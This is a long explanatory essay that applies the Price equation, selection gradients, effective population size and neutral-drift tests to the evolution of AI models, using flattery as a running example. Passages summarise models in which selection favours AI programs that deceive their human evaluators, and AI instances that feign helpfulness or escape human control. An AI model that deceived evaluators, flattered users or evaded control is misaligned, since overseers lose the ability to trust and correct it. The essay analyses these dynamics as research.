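George Price worked as a chemist and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory, and he published his equation in 1970. In the form given by Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, it is

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $z$ is the trait value of a variant, such as the percentage of its answers that flatter. $\bar{z}$ is the average over the population, using the weights chosen beforehand, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in that average over one generation.
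- $w$ is the fitness of a variant, here the number of copies it leaves. $\bar{w}$ is the average number.
- $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is the covariance of fitness and trait. To get it, multiply $w$ by $z$ for each variant, average the results, and subtract $\bar{w}$ times $\bar{z}$. It is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies.
- $\Delta z$ is the difference between a variant and its own copies. $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ is the average of $w$ times $\Delta z$, so variants that leave more copies count for more.

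The first term on the right is the contribution of selection. The second is usually called transmission, and Frank emphasises that it includes everything else that could change the trait. For AI systems, this means deliberate retraining, learning, and any bias in copying.

The copies of a variant have the trait value $z + \Delta z$, so the average in the next generation is $\mathrm{E}(w(z+\Delta z))/\bar{w}$. Subtracting the old average $\bar{z}$ leaves $\mathrm{E}(wz)/\bar{w} - \bar{z}$, which equals $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)/\bar{w}$, plus the transmission term $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)/\bar{w}$.

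For example, an assistant might have two equally common variants. The first flatters in 20% of its answers and the second in 60%, so the average is 40%. The first leaves one copy and the second leaves three, an average of two. The developers retrain every copy, which lowers its flattery rate by 10 percentage points, and retire the originals.

For the selection term, the average of $w$ times $z$ is (1 × 20 + 3 × 60)/2 = 100. Subtracting 2 × 40 gives a covariance of 20, and dividing by the average fitness of 2 gives +10 points. For the transmission term, the average of $w$ times $\Delta z$ is (1 × −10 + 3 × −10)/2 = −20, and dividing by 2 gives −10 points, so the total change is zero. Counting the copies directly gives the same result. One copy now flatters in 10% of its answers and three flatter in 50%, so the average is still 40%.

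Someone who tracked only the average would conclude that nothing was happening. The developers might decide that their retraining didn't work, although it took 10 points off every copy. If they had stopped retraining, the average would have risen to 50%.

Biologists know this kind of balance well, and *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) derives an equation for the point where improvement through selection and decay in transmission cancel out. The balance does not last in the assistant example. In the second round, the variants flatter in 10% and 50% of answers and make up a quarter and three-quarters of the population, respectively. If they again leave one and three copies, and the developers again take off 10 points, selection adds only 6 points and the average falls to 36%. Selection is weaker because the blunt variant is now rarer,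 which leaves less variation to select from.

A trend, like a flat line, doesn't show whether selection is acting or in which direction. Nettle simulated three populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learned from five singers in the previous generation. In the first population, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but simplified the songs slightly when they reproduced them. In the third, singers with more complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs enough to outweigh this preference. Songs became simpler in all three populations, and the three graphs look almost identical, although selection favoured simplicity in the first, was absent in the second and favoured complexity in the third. Nettle concludes that identifying selection in culture requires measuring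 fitness and its covariance with the trait.

Some critics consider the equation useless. Gardner and Frank both report that van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner and Frank accept that the equation is an identity, true of any two populations linked by descent, and that predicting anything with it requires further assumptions, such as the assumption in the second round above that each variant's fitness stayed the same. They defend it as a definition of selection that applies to any population.

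A test of the selection argument has to measure the size of the covariance and check whether chance could have produced it. The equation itself is not evidence, because it can split any change into these two terms, including a change that selection had nothing to do with.

### Who did the selecting

Even a large and reliable covariance term does not show who was responsible for it. Selection contributes +10 points whether the three copies of the flattering assistant exist because a product manager compared retention figures and approved them, because hobbyists liked the model and built on it, or because the assistant copied itself to rented servers that nobody was watching.

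Boudry and Friederich also point out that Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variation comes from or why some variants leave more descendants. Hendrycks says in an appendix that he ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because there is no theoretical difference between them in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

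They seem right, so a positive covariance cannot settle the dispute between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. To do that, a researcher would need records of who started each copy and whether anyone could have prevented it.

### Traits that travel together

The covariance term includes any association between a trait and copying, whatever the reason. If flattering models are also cheap to run, flattery will covary positively with fitness even if people care only about cost. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) gave biologists a method for separating such traits and illustrated it with the survival of house sparrows and pentatomid bugs in severe weather.

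Their method, multiple regression, estimates how fitness changes with each trait while the other measured traits stay the same. Suppose there are ten models, again with invented numbers.

| Running cost | Answers that flatter | Number of models | Copies left by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 4 | 3 |
| Low | 20% | 1 | 3 |
| High | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| High | 20% | 4 | 1 |

The flattering models leave an average of 2.6 copies each, and the blunt ones leave 1.4. If the copies are exact, average flattery rises from 40% to 46%, and all 6 points count as selection in the Price equation. But among the cheap models, flattering and blunt ones leave the same number of copies each, and the same is true among the expensive models.

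The regression has the form

$$\frac{w}{\bar{w}} = a + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 f + \text{error}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a cheap model and 0 for an expensive one, and $f$ is the percentage of answers that flatter. The coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are called selection gradients. Here the fit is exact, with $a$ = 0.5, $\beta_1$ = 1 and $\beta_2$ = 0. Selection acts directly on cost and not at all on flattery, which rises only as a correlated response.

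The size of the response depends on what the copies inherit. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) give the standard equation as $\Delta z = G\beta$, where $\beta$ is the list of selection gradients and $G$ is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. For exact copies of AI models, the trait covariances across the models can replace $G$. In this example, the covariance between cheapness and flattery is 6, and multiplying it by the gradient of 1 for cheapness gives the 6-point rise in flattery.

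Lande and Arnold distinguish selection within a generation from the evolutionary response in the next. AI systems can easily undergo selection without that response. A company might retire all its blunt assistants because customers dropped them, then train the next assistant from scratch in the same way as before. Blunt answers would then return even though selection had occurred.

Stinchcombe and colleagues note that selection gradients can separate direct from indirect selection only for traits that someone has measured. If nobody had recorded running costs in the example, a regression on flattery alone would have given a positive gradient, and flattery would have looked like the reason for the copying. Many other things might affect how often an AI model is copied, such as its licence, its release date and the fame of its publisher.

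Separating the effects of the traits also requires models that combine them in unusual ways. Only two of the ten models are cheap and blunt or expensive and flattering. Without those two, a regression could not separate the effect of cost from that of flattery. Biologists often cannot avoid this problem, but an AI researcher can sometimes fine-tune a cheap model to be blunt, publish it, and see how many people build on it.

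### Acquired changes and mixed parentage

When someone fine-tunes a language model to write legal letters, every copy of the tuned model inherits that ability, whereas a dog that learns to fetch does not have puppies that already know how. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who proposed a theory of evolution before Darwin.

As Nettle explains, these changes belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. For genes, that term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA accurately and mutations are random with respect to their usefulness. Biologists can therefore often treat steady change in one direction as a sign of selection. That inference is unsafe for AI systems, because developers retrain models to change them in a particular direction, so the transmission term will usually be large.

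Lo and Zhao's model gives another reason to expect this. They compare a population that adapts only by selection with one whose members also pass on what they learn, and one whose members generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start. Inherited learning removes that delay, and searching among variants is faster still, as long as learning is effective enough. If AI systems resemble the model, most fast adaptation will come through transmission.

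The search can also go wrong if Lo and Zhao's agents evaluate their variants against a mistaken target. Generating more variants then only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection acts on actual results, so it can eventually correct the population, but this may be slow. The two terms of the Price equation would then have opposite signs, with selection moving the population towards the right behaviour.

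Whether a change counts as transmission also depends on the unit. Suppose a developer fine-tunes twenty versions of a model, publishes the one that test users like most and deletes the rest. If the units are published models, the parent has one descendant, and the whole difference between them is transmission. If the units are all the versions, including the deleted ones, the developer's choice among the twenty is selection. Frank shows that one can expand the transmission term in this way by applying the equation again inside each group. So a study of published models may find almost no selection because all the selection happened before publication.

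When retraining changes some variants more than others, the split can also depend on which version of the equation is used. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version in which the selection term relates a parent's fitness to the trait of its offspring, and the transmission term gives every parent the same weight. In the example with two assistants, selection accounts for +10 points in both versions. Now suppose retraining halves each variant's flattery, from 20% to 10% and from 60% to 30%. The average then falls by 15 points. Price's version divides this into +10 for selection and −25 for retraining, while the other gives +5 and −20. Both are valid because there is no uniquely correct way to divide the effect of copying a variant more often and also changing it more. A researcher should choose one version in advance, as with the weighting.

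Mixed parentage is manageable if the parents are few and known. Frank's definitions allow a descendant to have several ancestors, each credited with a fraction of it. If someone merges a model that flatters in 20% of its answers with one that flatters in 60%, and the result flatters in 35%, each parent could count as having left half a descendant. The transmission term would then include a rise of 15 points from the first parent and a fall of 25 from the second. The equal split is a convention, and a merge that takes most of its parameters from one parent might justify a different one.

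Some models have no parent in the population because a company trained them from scratch. The original Price equation does not account for them. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) cites Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's 2008 generalisation of the equation, which allows for immigration and recombination.

Borrowed ideas are the hardest case. Drexler remarks that bats will never share the wings that birds evolved, whereas an AI team can adopt another team's invention as soon as it appears in a paper or in published code. Suppose one company's flattering assistant becomes popular, and three rivals retrain their own assistants to sound like it. If the units are models, the original has no new descendants, and the rivals' change of tone counts as transmission within their own lineages. If the unit is the practice of training for a flattering tone, it has been copied three times because it succeeded.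 A study of model lineages would miss this kind of selection. Researchers studying practices would need to know where each company got the idea, which companies seldom disclose.

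## Counting generations and effective population size in frontier models

Hendrycks writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations means one every 42 minutes, and a billion means one every two and a half seconds. The leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, have changed far more slowly than either rate.

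### Releases since March 2023

Between March 2023 and September 2026, OpenAI's main line had about fifteen releases, not counting smaller and cheaper models: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, six updates numbered 5.1 to 5.6, and GPT-6. Anthropic's Claude line went from 1 to 5.5 in the same period, also with about fifteen version numbers. Different rules for what to include might give a count of twelve or twenty.

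Fifteen releases make at most fourteen generations, since the first has no parent in the count. The true number is probably lower because some releases were siblings. GPT-4.1 and o3, for instance, came out within days of each other, so neither can descend from the other. Ten or eleven generations seems a fair estimate, or about three a year. Lo and Zhao assume a similar pace in their model of human and AI coevolution, where a generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts three months to a year. That would give four to fourteen generations since March 2023.

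New base models, which developers train from scratch, are rarer still. OpenAI described GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 as newly trained, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic regularly discloses which releases share a base model. Counting whole version numbers would suggest three base models for OpenAI and five for Anthropic. This method is unreliable because it misses GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but three to five per company is a reasonable guess.

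When a company trains an old model further, the new version inherits most of what was in the weights, including traits nobody has noticed. A new base model inherits only what the developers carry over, such as data and training methods. A trait that exists only in the weights may therefore last just a few releases before a new base model removes it.

Counting smaller updates would raise the total. Hendrycks says that web browsers evolve weekly through patches and change more substantially each year. If developers had updated their chatbots every week since March 2023, that would make about 185 generations. The millions of generations he forecasts belong to a later stage, in which AI systems develop their own successors and might change their code thousands of times an hour. The release count doesn't refute that forecast, but it does mean the forecast can't explain how GPT-6 came to differ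 from GPT-4.

### Effective population size

Selection also needs enough lineages, because in a small population chance can easily outweigh a modest advantage. Biologists measure the strength of chance by the effective population size, Ne. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, define it as the size of an idealised population that would experience drift at the same rate as the real one. In the idealised population, each new member copies a parent picked at random from the previous generation, and no trait affects anyone's chances. If the real population stays the same size, then

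$$N_e = \frac{N-1}{\sigma^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of members and $\sigma^2$ is the variance in how many descendants they leave.

Suppose that, of ten lineages, one leaves five descendants, five leave one each, and four leave none, so the average is one. The variance is the mean squared distance from that average. The lineage with five descendants contributes 16, the four with none contribute 1 each, and the other five contribute 0, so the variance is 20/10 = 2. Ne is therefore (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5, and chance acts about as strongly as it would in an ideal population of four or five. If the parents of all ten new lineages had been chosen at random, the expected variance would have been 0.9, and the formula would have given 10.

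A past shortage of lineages can keep effective population size low even after numbers recover. Deffner and colleagues compare a stable population of 500 people with a population of 1,000 that had shrunk to ten people ten generations earlier. The larger population has an effective size of only about 92. If one person in ten invents a new variant of a cultural trait instead of copying, they expect 41 variants in the larger population and 223 in the smaller one. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* gives the general relationship, in which diversity settles at $2N_e\mu$, where $\mu$ is the rate at which new variants appear. An AI industry in which most companies had recently copied one or two designs would likewise have less variety for selection to act on than the number of companies suggests.

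Effective population size (Ne) can also differ between traits in the same population. If every company imitates one popular chatbot's tone but writes its own safety training, Ne is smaller for tone than for the traits that safety training shapes.

The formula measures the strength of chance only if luck caused the unequal numbers of descendants. If one lineage left five descendants because of a heritable trait, selection caused some of the variance of 2. Separating selection from chance requires comparing the observed numbers with those that random copying would produce, and one generation of ten lineages provides very little data for that comparison.

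### When selection outweighs chance

Suppose half of the ten lineages carry a trait with a selection coefficient $s$ of 0.1, meaning that carriers leave about 10% more descendants than non-carriers. In one generation, selection raises the trait's share by roughly $s \times p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its current share, or 2.5 percentage points here. The typical random change is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N_e}$, which is about 24 points in either direction when $N_e$ is 4.5.

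The small effects of selection add up over generations, while random changes partly cancel. But drift limits how long this can continue, because it tends to eliminate one variant or the other after a number of generations comparable to $N_e$. Over $N_e$ generations, selection changes a variant's frequency by about $N_e s \times p(1-p)$ and drift changes it by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Selection therefore usually decides the outcome only when $N_e s$ is well above 1, and in this example it is 0.45.

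The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived an approximate formula for the probability that a trait eventually takes over:

$$\frac{1-e^{-2N_e s p}}{1-e^{-2N_e s}}$$

With an Ne of 4.5, the favoured trait in the example has about a 61% chance of winning, compared with 50% if it gave no advantage. With an Ne of 450, it would be almost certain to win. A larger advantage would also raise its chance. If carriers left twice as many descendants, s would be 1, and even ten lineages would give an Ne times s of 4.5.

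Even the example may overstate selection among closed models, because each company normally replaces its model with its own next one. If every lineage leaves exactly one successor, the variance in the number of successors is zero, so there is neither drift nor selection among lineages. In the Price equation, all of the change in the models' average traits would then count as transmission. Selection could still appear if a researcher weighted the models by users or computing power, or if companies that left the market had different traits from those that stayed.

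### How long a takeover takes

To see how much the number of generations matters by itself, suppose there are so many lineages that we can ignore chance. A trait found in 1% of them has odds of 1 to 99. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times higher. If the odds grow by a factor of $e^s$ in each generation, the time needed is

$$t = \frac{\ln 9801}{s} = \frac{9.19}{0.1} \approx 92 \text{ generations}$$

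This treats s as the difference in logarithmic growth rates. If carriers leave exactly 1.1 copies for every copy that others leave, the answer is 96, which makes no practical difference.

| Advantage (s) | Generations from 1% to 99% | At three releases a year | If prompts are copied hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 919 | 306 years | 38 days |
| 0.1 | 92 | 31 years | 4 days |
| 0.5 | 18 | 6 years | 18 hours |
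| 1 | 9 | 3 years | 9 hours |

An advantage that takes 31 years to spread through model releases takes four days to spread through prompts that a program copies every hour. So it is consistent to expect rapid evolution among agents and almost none among frontier models.

A rare trait could not have taken over the leading models since March 2023 without a very large advantage. To go from 1% to 99% in fourteen generations, models with the trait would have had to leave nearly twice as many copies as models without it in each generation. A much smaller advantage can produce a smaller shift, especially in a common trait. With a selection coefficient (s) of 0.1, a trait that started at 50% would reach 80% in fourteen generations, while one that started at 1% would reach only 4%. Anyone testing for selection among frontier models should therefore look at traits that were widespread in 2023.

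### Directed change and unreleased candidates

One reply is that AI development doesn't need 92 generations, because people and AI systems make changes on purpose instead of waiting for lucky ones. Lo and Zhao's comparison of selection with inherited learning and search shows how much difference this makes. Under selection alone, the time the best-adapted members take to spread grows with the logarithm of how rare they are at the start. If they have a growth advantage of 0.1, making them ten times rarer adds about 23 generations. If there are none at the start, selection can't produce them, because the model has no mutation.

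Suppose instead that the badly adapted members learn, closing half of the remaining gap in each generation, and pass on the improvement. Less than 1% of the gap is left after seven generations. If each lineage also generates five variants of itself and keeps the best before learning, two generations are typically enough. That figure assumes the easiest kind of problem in Lo and Zhao's model, where a single variant can close almost the whole gap. On harder problems, generating more variants helps less, and the gain approaches a ceiling. The model also assumes that every variant moves in the right direction, but variants in real experiments with AI systems often don't.

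This reply is correct about speed, but it makes selection a less likely cause of the change. In Lo and Zhao's model, learning makes the lineages more alike, so the better-adapted ones lose their advantage and selection weakens. The long-run rate of adaptation in the model depends on learning and search, not on the growth advantage.

The release count leaves out any selection before publication, among the candidates and checkpoints (versions saved during training) that a company discards. Even a few rounds of this selection could have a large effect. As an invented example, suppose a company chooses the highest-scoring of ten candidates on a test of user satisfaction. The candidates' flattery rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 with the score. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so each choice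 raises flattery by about 0.5 × 1.54 × 5 = 3.9 points. Over ten releases, flattery would rise by roughly 38 points, though chance would typically add or subtract about 14.

The calculation assumes that each new batch varies around the previous winner, which may not hold if developers switch to a new base model. It also assumes that nobody trains the flattery back out, and that developers select for satisfaction without wanting the flattery itself. So a small number of releases is strong evidence against much selection between public models, but only weak evidence against selection inside companies. To measure selection inside companies, a researcher would need the scores and traits of the discarded candidates, which companies seldom publish.

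### Tyler Cowen's request for a formal model

In the April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments when a model would have been more useful. Cowen said any model should allow for people reproducing and recommending the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and for people using principal-agent contracts, which are meant to get someone to act in an employer's interest. He doubted that most people would choose ruthless assistants, since they don't look for ruthless employees.

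Two models from 2026 supply much of what he asked for. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* gives humans control of fitness, defined as the computing power they allocate to a program's descendants. Each program designs its successors with fixed probabilities. The possible designs form an infinite branching tree, so no lineage ever returns to an earlier design. The model therefore replaces biology's small, roughly reversible mutations with large, irreversible steps.

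Fitness need not increase under these assumptions. A program might design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and selection cannot prevent this if there is no better branch to favour. Long-run success depends on how well a program's descendants do, so counting only immediate copies can pick out the wrong lineage. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while a rival and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one round the first lineage is ahead by 3 to 2, after two rounds it is behind by 3 to 4, and from then on the rival lineage doubles every round while the first stays at 3.

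The theory guarantees that average fitness will rise to the highest reachable level if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which produces only more copies of itself. Locked copies preserve successful designs when new ones turn out badly. A developer who kept old models running and gave them computing power in proportion to their success would come close to meeting the locking condition. Companies that withdraw their old models don't meet it, although they could restore the models from stored weights.

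The theory's result on deception is relevant to Cowen's first ingredient. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving its human evaluators. If programs inherit the two independently and both conditions hold, the population eventually maximises both capability and success at deception. People who reproduce only the systems that please them can still end up with deceptive ones, because deception is one way of pleasing them. The paper suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Selection would then still favour exploiting flaws in the tests, but not deceiving human evaluators in particular.

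The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and it might not hold if deceptive programs tended to design less capable successors or if developers cut off the lineages they caught deceiving. The model also leaves out merging and communication between systems, both of which already happen. The result describes where the population ends up after unlimited time, but it doesn't give the number of generations needed to get there.

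Lo and Zhao's coevolution model is closer to Cowen's contracts, because people in it can reward AI instances that help them. Selection favours full helpfulness if r(2a − 1) ≥ c, where r is the reward, a is how often people correctly identify helpful instances, and c is the cost of helping. For example, if helping costs 10% of an instance's resources and people are right 90% of the time, the reward must be at least 12.5% of what an instance normally earns. No reward is large enough if people are right only half the time.

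Penalties can also favour honest compliance if they are neither too weak nor too strong. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces fitness by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%, and people misjudge one instance in ten. Selection then favours honest compliance only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an offender's copies.

These incentives differ from real contracts. An employee can anticipate a bonus and work harder, but Lo and Zhao's types never respond to anything, and rewards only change how many copies each type leaves. The model therefore can't be used to answer Cowen's question about whether AI systems are averse to risk.

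Lo and Zhao give a lower bound on how long selection takes. If the favoured type starts out rarer than another, the expected time to overtake it is at least the logarithm of their initial ratio, divided by the difference in their growth rates. The takeover table uses the same formula. They also simulated what happens when people stop penalising self-directed behaviour, using 101 types that ranged from fully self-directed to fully helpful. Selection eventually favoured populations in which helpful actions made up 20% to 48% of the total. But helpful actions still averaged at least 87% over the first human generation, which was counted as 50 AI generations. The population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to its final mix, or about 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year.

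The process is so slow because types close to the best mix grow at almost the same rate, so selection between them is weak. Change can be much faster when the types differ more. If helping reduces growth by 5% per generation and people restore failed systems regardless of how they behaved, the ratio of fully helpful to fully self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 generations.

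Both models assume populations are large enough to ignore drift, so neither includes effective population size. That assumption is reasonable for millions of running instances that people restore or shut down separately. It is much less reasonable for ten companies' model lines, where chance could eliminate the favoured type long before 600 generations had passed.

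## Ruling out chance with neutral models

If an industry has only ten model lines, a trait can spread from two of them to five without anyone preferring it. To judge whether luck is a plausible cause of such a rise, a researcher can use a neutral model to calculate how large a rise luck would typically produce. A neutral model assumes that the trait doesn't affect which lines are copied.

### Random copying, step by step

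The simplest version, which Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) apply to culture in *Random drift and culture change*, needs only a number of individuals $N$ and an innovation rate $\mu$. Each individual carries one variant, such as a first name or a pottery motif. In every round:

1. $N$ new individuals replace the old ones.
2. Each newcomer picks a member of the previous round at random and copies its variant, with probability $1-\mu$.
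3. Otherwise, the newcomer gets a variant that has never existed before.

A newcomer has a 30% chance of copying a variant that 30% of individuals carry. Common variants therefore get more copies, even though nobody prefers them.

The model predicts that the average frequency of a group of variants that appeared at about the same time stays constant, but the variance grows as they age. Most variants disappear and a few become very common, and we can't predict which will happen to a variant from anything about it.

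Random copying makes popularity extremely uneven. In Bentley and colleagues' simulations, the number of variants with a given popularity fell roughly as a power of that popularity, with an exponent between about 1.5 and 2, so variants ten times as popular were about 30 to 100 times as rare. Random copying would therefore also give a few AI models most of the downloads, so this pattern is not evidence that the leading models have any special trait.

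The model also predicts how quickly a popularity chart changes. According to one formula, a list of the top $y$ variants gains about $y\sqrt{\mu}$ new entries per round, whatever the population size. If 4% of newcomers innovate, a top ten should gain about two new entries each round. In *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models*, Evans and Giometto (2011) found that the formula is only approximate in the model above and fails in the Moran model, where individuals are replaced one at a time.

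### Names, pots and patents

Bentley and colleagues compared the model with three sets of records. First names in a sample of 6.3 million Americans from the 1990 census closely followed a power law, with an exponent of 1.93 for women and 1.73 for men. The sample had 3.5 times as many different female names as male ones, from which the model predicts a difference of 0.13 between the exponents. The measured difference was close to this in separate records of baby names (0.14) but larger in the census itself (0.20).

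The pottery came from early farming settlements in a German valley, where archaeologists had identified 35 decorative motifs from a 400-year period. The model predicted lower exponents for smaller settlements, but all the exponents were about the same. Bentley and colleagues concluded that potters throughout the valley copied one another and so formed a single population. That may be right, but someone can easily make a neutral model fit by redefining the population after seeing the results.

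Patent citations fitted less well. They followed a power law only above about ten citations, and the power law was too steep for the simulation to reproduce. Bentley and colleagues suggest that the legal duty to cite relevant patents may explain this.

Later work challenged two of these results. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, found that deterministic forces almost entirely govern the popularity of baby names, even though its distribution looks like pure drift. They compare a name's rise and fall to an infection. Shennan, who had also worked on the 2004 paper, studied pottery decoration in early Neolithic Central Europe with Kandler (2013). They concluded that neutral evolution does not adequately describe how the frequencies of decorations changed.

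Both of these studies looked at change over time, which seems to be a much better test than the shape of a distribution. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that selection in a fluctuating environment can look neutral. A neutral model may be most useful for picking out exceptions. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, 2004) found that drift explained 50 years of changes in the popularity of American dog breeds, apart from large shifts in certain breeds, which need another explanation.

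### From 20% to 50% in five generations

Suppose that 20% of the models in a population flatter their users, and that five generations later 50% do. If copying is blind to flattery, the variance of its share after $t$ generations is

$$p(1-p)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N_e}\right)^t\right]$$

where $p$ is the starting share and $N_e$ is the effective population size, which sets the strength of chance. With an $N_e$ of 10, this comes to 0.16 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.066. The standard deviation is the square root, 0.26, or 26 percentage points.

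| Effective population size (Ne) | Standard deviation after five generations | Size of the 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 points | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 33 | 15 points | 2 standard deviations |
| 100 | 9 points | 3.4 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 10.6 standard deviations |

Drift could easily produce this rise if Ne is 10, but it is an implausible cause if Ne is 1,000. Without an estimate of Ne, we can therefore tell very little about whether chance could explain a rise in a trait.

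For small populations, simulating the exact probabilities is better than relying on standard deviations. A share that starts at 20% can rise by 26 points but can't fall by that much, so the distribution is lopsided.

### The frequency increment test

The effective population size, Ne, is often unknown. The first and last measurements are then not enough to rule out chance, because strong selection in a large population and chance alone in a small one could produce the same rise. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, therefore also use the measurements in between, which should fluctuate irregularly if chance is strong.

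Their frequency increment test needs at least three measurements. It first rescales each change in frequency:

$$Y = \frac{p' - p}{\sqrt{2T\,p(1-p)}}$$

Here $p$ is the trait's share at one measurement, $p'$ is its share at the next, and $T$ is the time between them. The division corrects for drift moving a share further over longer intervals and when the share is near 50%. Under drift, the $Y$ values should scatter around zero with a constant variance that depends on Ne. A t-test checks whether their average is further from zero than expected from their scatter. The statistic is $\bar{Y}/(S/\sqrt{L})$, where $L$ is the number of $Y$ values, $\bar{Y}$ is their average and $S$ is their standard deviation.

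For example, here are two invented paths from 20% to 50%:

- Steady: 20, 27, 31, 40, 43, 50. The statistic is 5.3, and drift would produce one at least that far from zero about 0.6% of the time.
- Jagged: 20, 35, 25, 45, 30, 50. The statistic is 0.9, and drift would produce one at least that far from zero about 40% of the time.

The scatter in the steady path is about what drift would cause with an Ne of 300, and the scatter in the jagged path suggests an Ne of about 7. Five increments give only a rough estimate of Ne, but that is enough to separate these two cases.

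Feder and colleagues also tried the test on laboratory populations. It rejected drift in all the yeast populations that had passed through bottlenecks of about 10,000 or more cells, but in only about 34% of those with bottlenecks of about 1,000. In viruses evolving at high temperature, sampled ten or fewer at a time, it detected selection on only one mutation, although most were probably beneficial. The test also loses power when selection is very strong, because a trait may take over completely between two measurements.

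### English verbs

In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (2017), Newberry, Ahern and colleagues applied the test to English grammar. They took 36 verbs with two competing past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", from a corpus of more than 400 million words of American English, and counted 704,081 uses between 1810 and 2009. For each verb, they grouped the years into 6 to 13 periods and ran the test on the share of regular forms.

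Drift could explain the changes in most of the 36 verbs. The test rejected it at the 5% level for six. Four of these were becoming irregular (lit, woke, snuck and dove) and two regular (weaved and smelled). Newberry and colleagues estimate that 30% of the six are false discoveries, which is roughly the 1.8 one would expect from testing 36 verbs at the 5% level.

Newberry and colleagues also studied how "say not that" gave way to "don't say that". The test rejected drift for the spread of "do" in negative statements and commands, but not in questions. They suggest that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that people then preferred it elsewhere for consistency. The test cannot establish that chance made "do" common in questions, because failing to reject drift doesn't show that drift was responsible. Newberry and colleagues make the same point about "knit", which was probably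 under selection too weak to detect.

### Time bins and lookalikes

Newberry and colleagues had to decide how many years to put in each period, or bin. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with 13 ways of binning the same data. The broad result held up, with most binnings giving between three and seven verbs under selection, but the verbs were often different. "Sneak" passed the test in almost every binning with periods of varying length and in none with periods of equal length. Doubling the number of bins changed the result for "wed".

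Binning can also hide a change. With Newberry and colleagues' bins, "burned" already made up 86% of uses in the first period, so there was little change left for the test to detect. With ten-year bins, its share rose from 36% to 62% to 82% in the first three decades, which looks much more like strong selection.

Karjus and colleagues then ran the test on simulated data, where they knew whether drift alone had produced the changes. Without binning, the test wrongly rejected drift about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate, but merging generations into bins raised the error rate. Binning smooths out the jaggedness that the test relies on. Newberry and colleagues themselves show a simulated example in which binning turns random drift into a smooth S-shaped curve, which linguists often take as a sign of a directional force.

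Newer methods help with part of this problem. In *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, a neural network trained on simulated histories gave consistent answers for 24 of the 36 verbs. In *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) replaced the test's bell-curve approximation with a more accurate one and compared each verb with 1,000 simulated neutral histories. They still found that some results depended on the bins, and they think some changes are hard to classify. "Burn" and "spill", which Newberry and colleagues had thought drift could explain, were among the clearest cases of selection in their analysis.

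The other problem is that quite different kinds of copying can produce the same totals, and more accurate statistics cannot solve it. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* describes two explanations of fashion, that people copy those of higher status and that they copy at random. Karjus and colleagues endorse a suggestion from archaeology to use such data to rule out processes that probably did not operate, instead of trying to identify the single one that did.

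### A baseline for AI systems

None of these studies were about AI, and a test designed for microbes or verbs could easily misclassify the ordinary workings of the AI industry as selection. A neutral model only has to lack selection, as *Random copying in space* (2011) points out, so it does not have to assume that everyone mixes and copies at random. It can include fame, rankings and companies of very different sizes, as long as copying does not depend on the trait.

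**Popularity-driven copying.** The basic neutral model already allows for copying in proportion to popularity. But developers may favour popular models more strongly than that, because they have better documentation and more people to ask for help. Suppose each of two models is copied with a probability proportional to the square of its share of the population. A model that starts at 60% then rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three generations. If that model happens to flatter users, flattery rises with it, and the frequency increment test would probably report selection.

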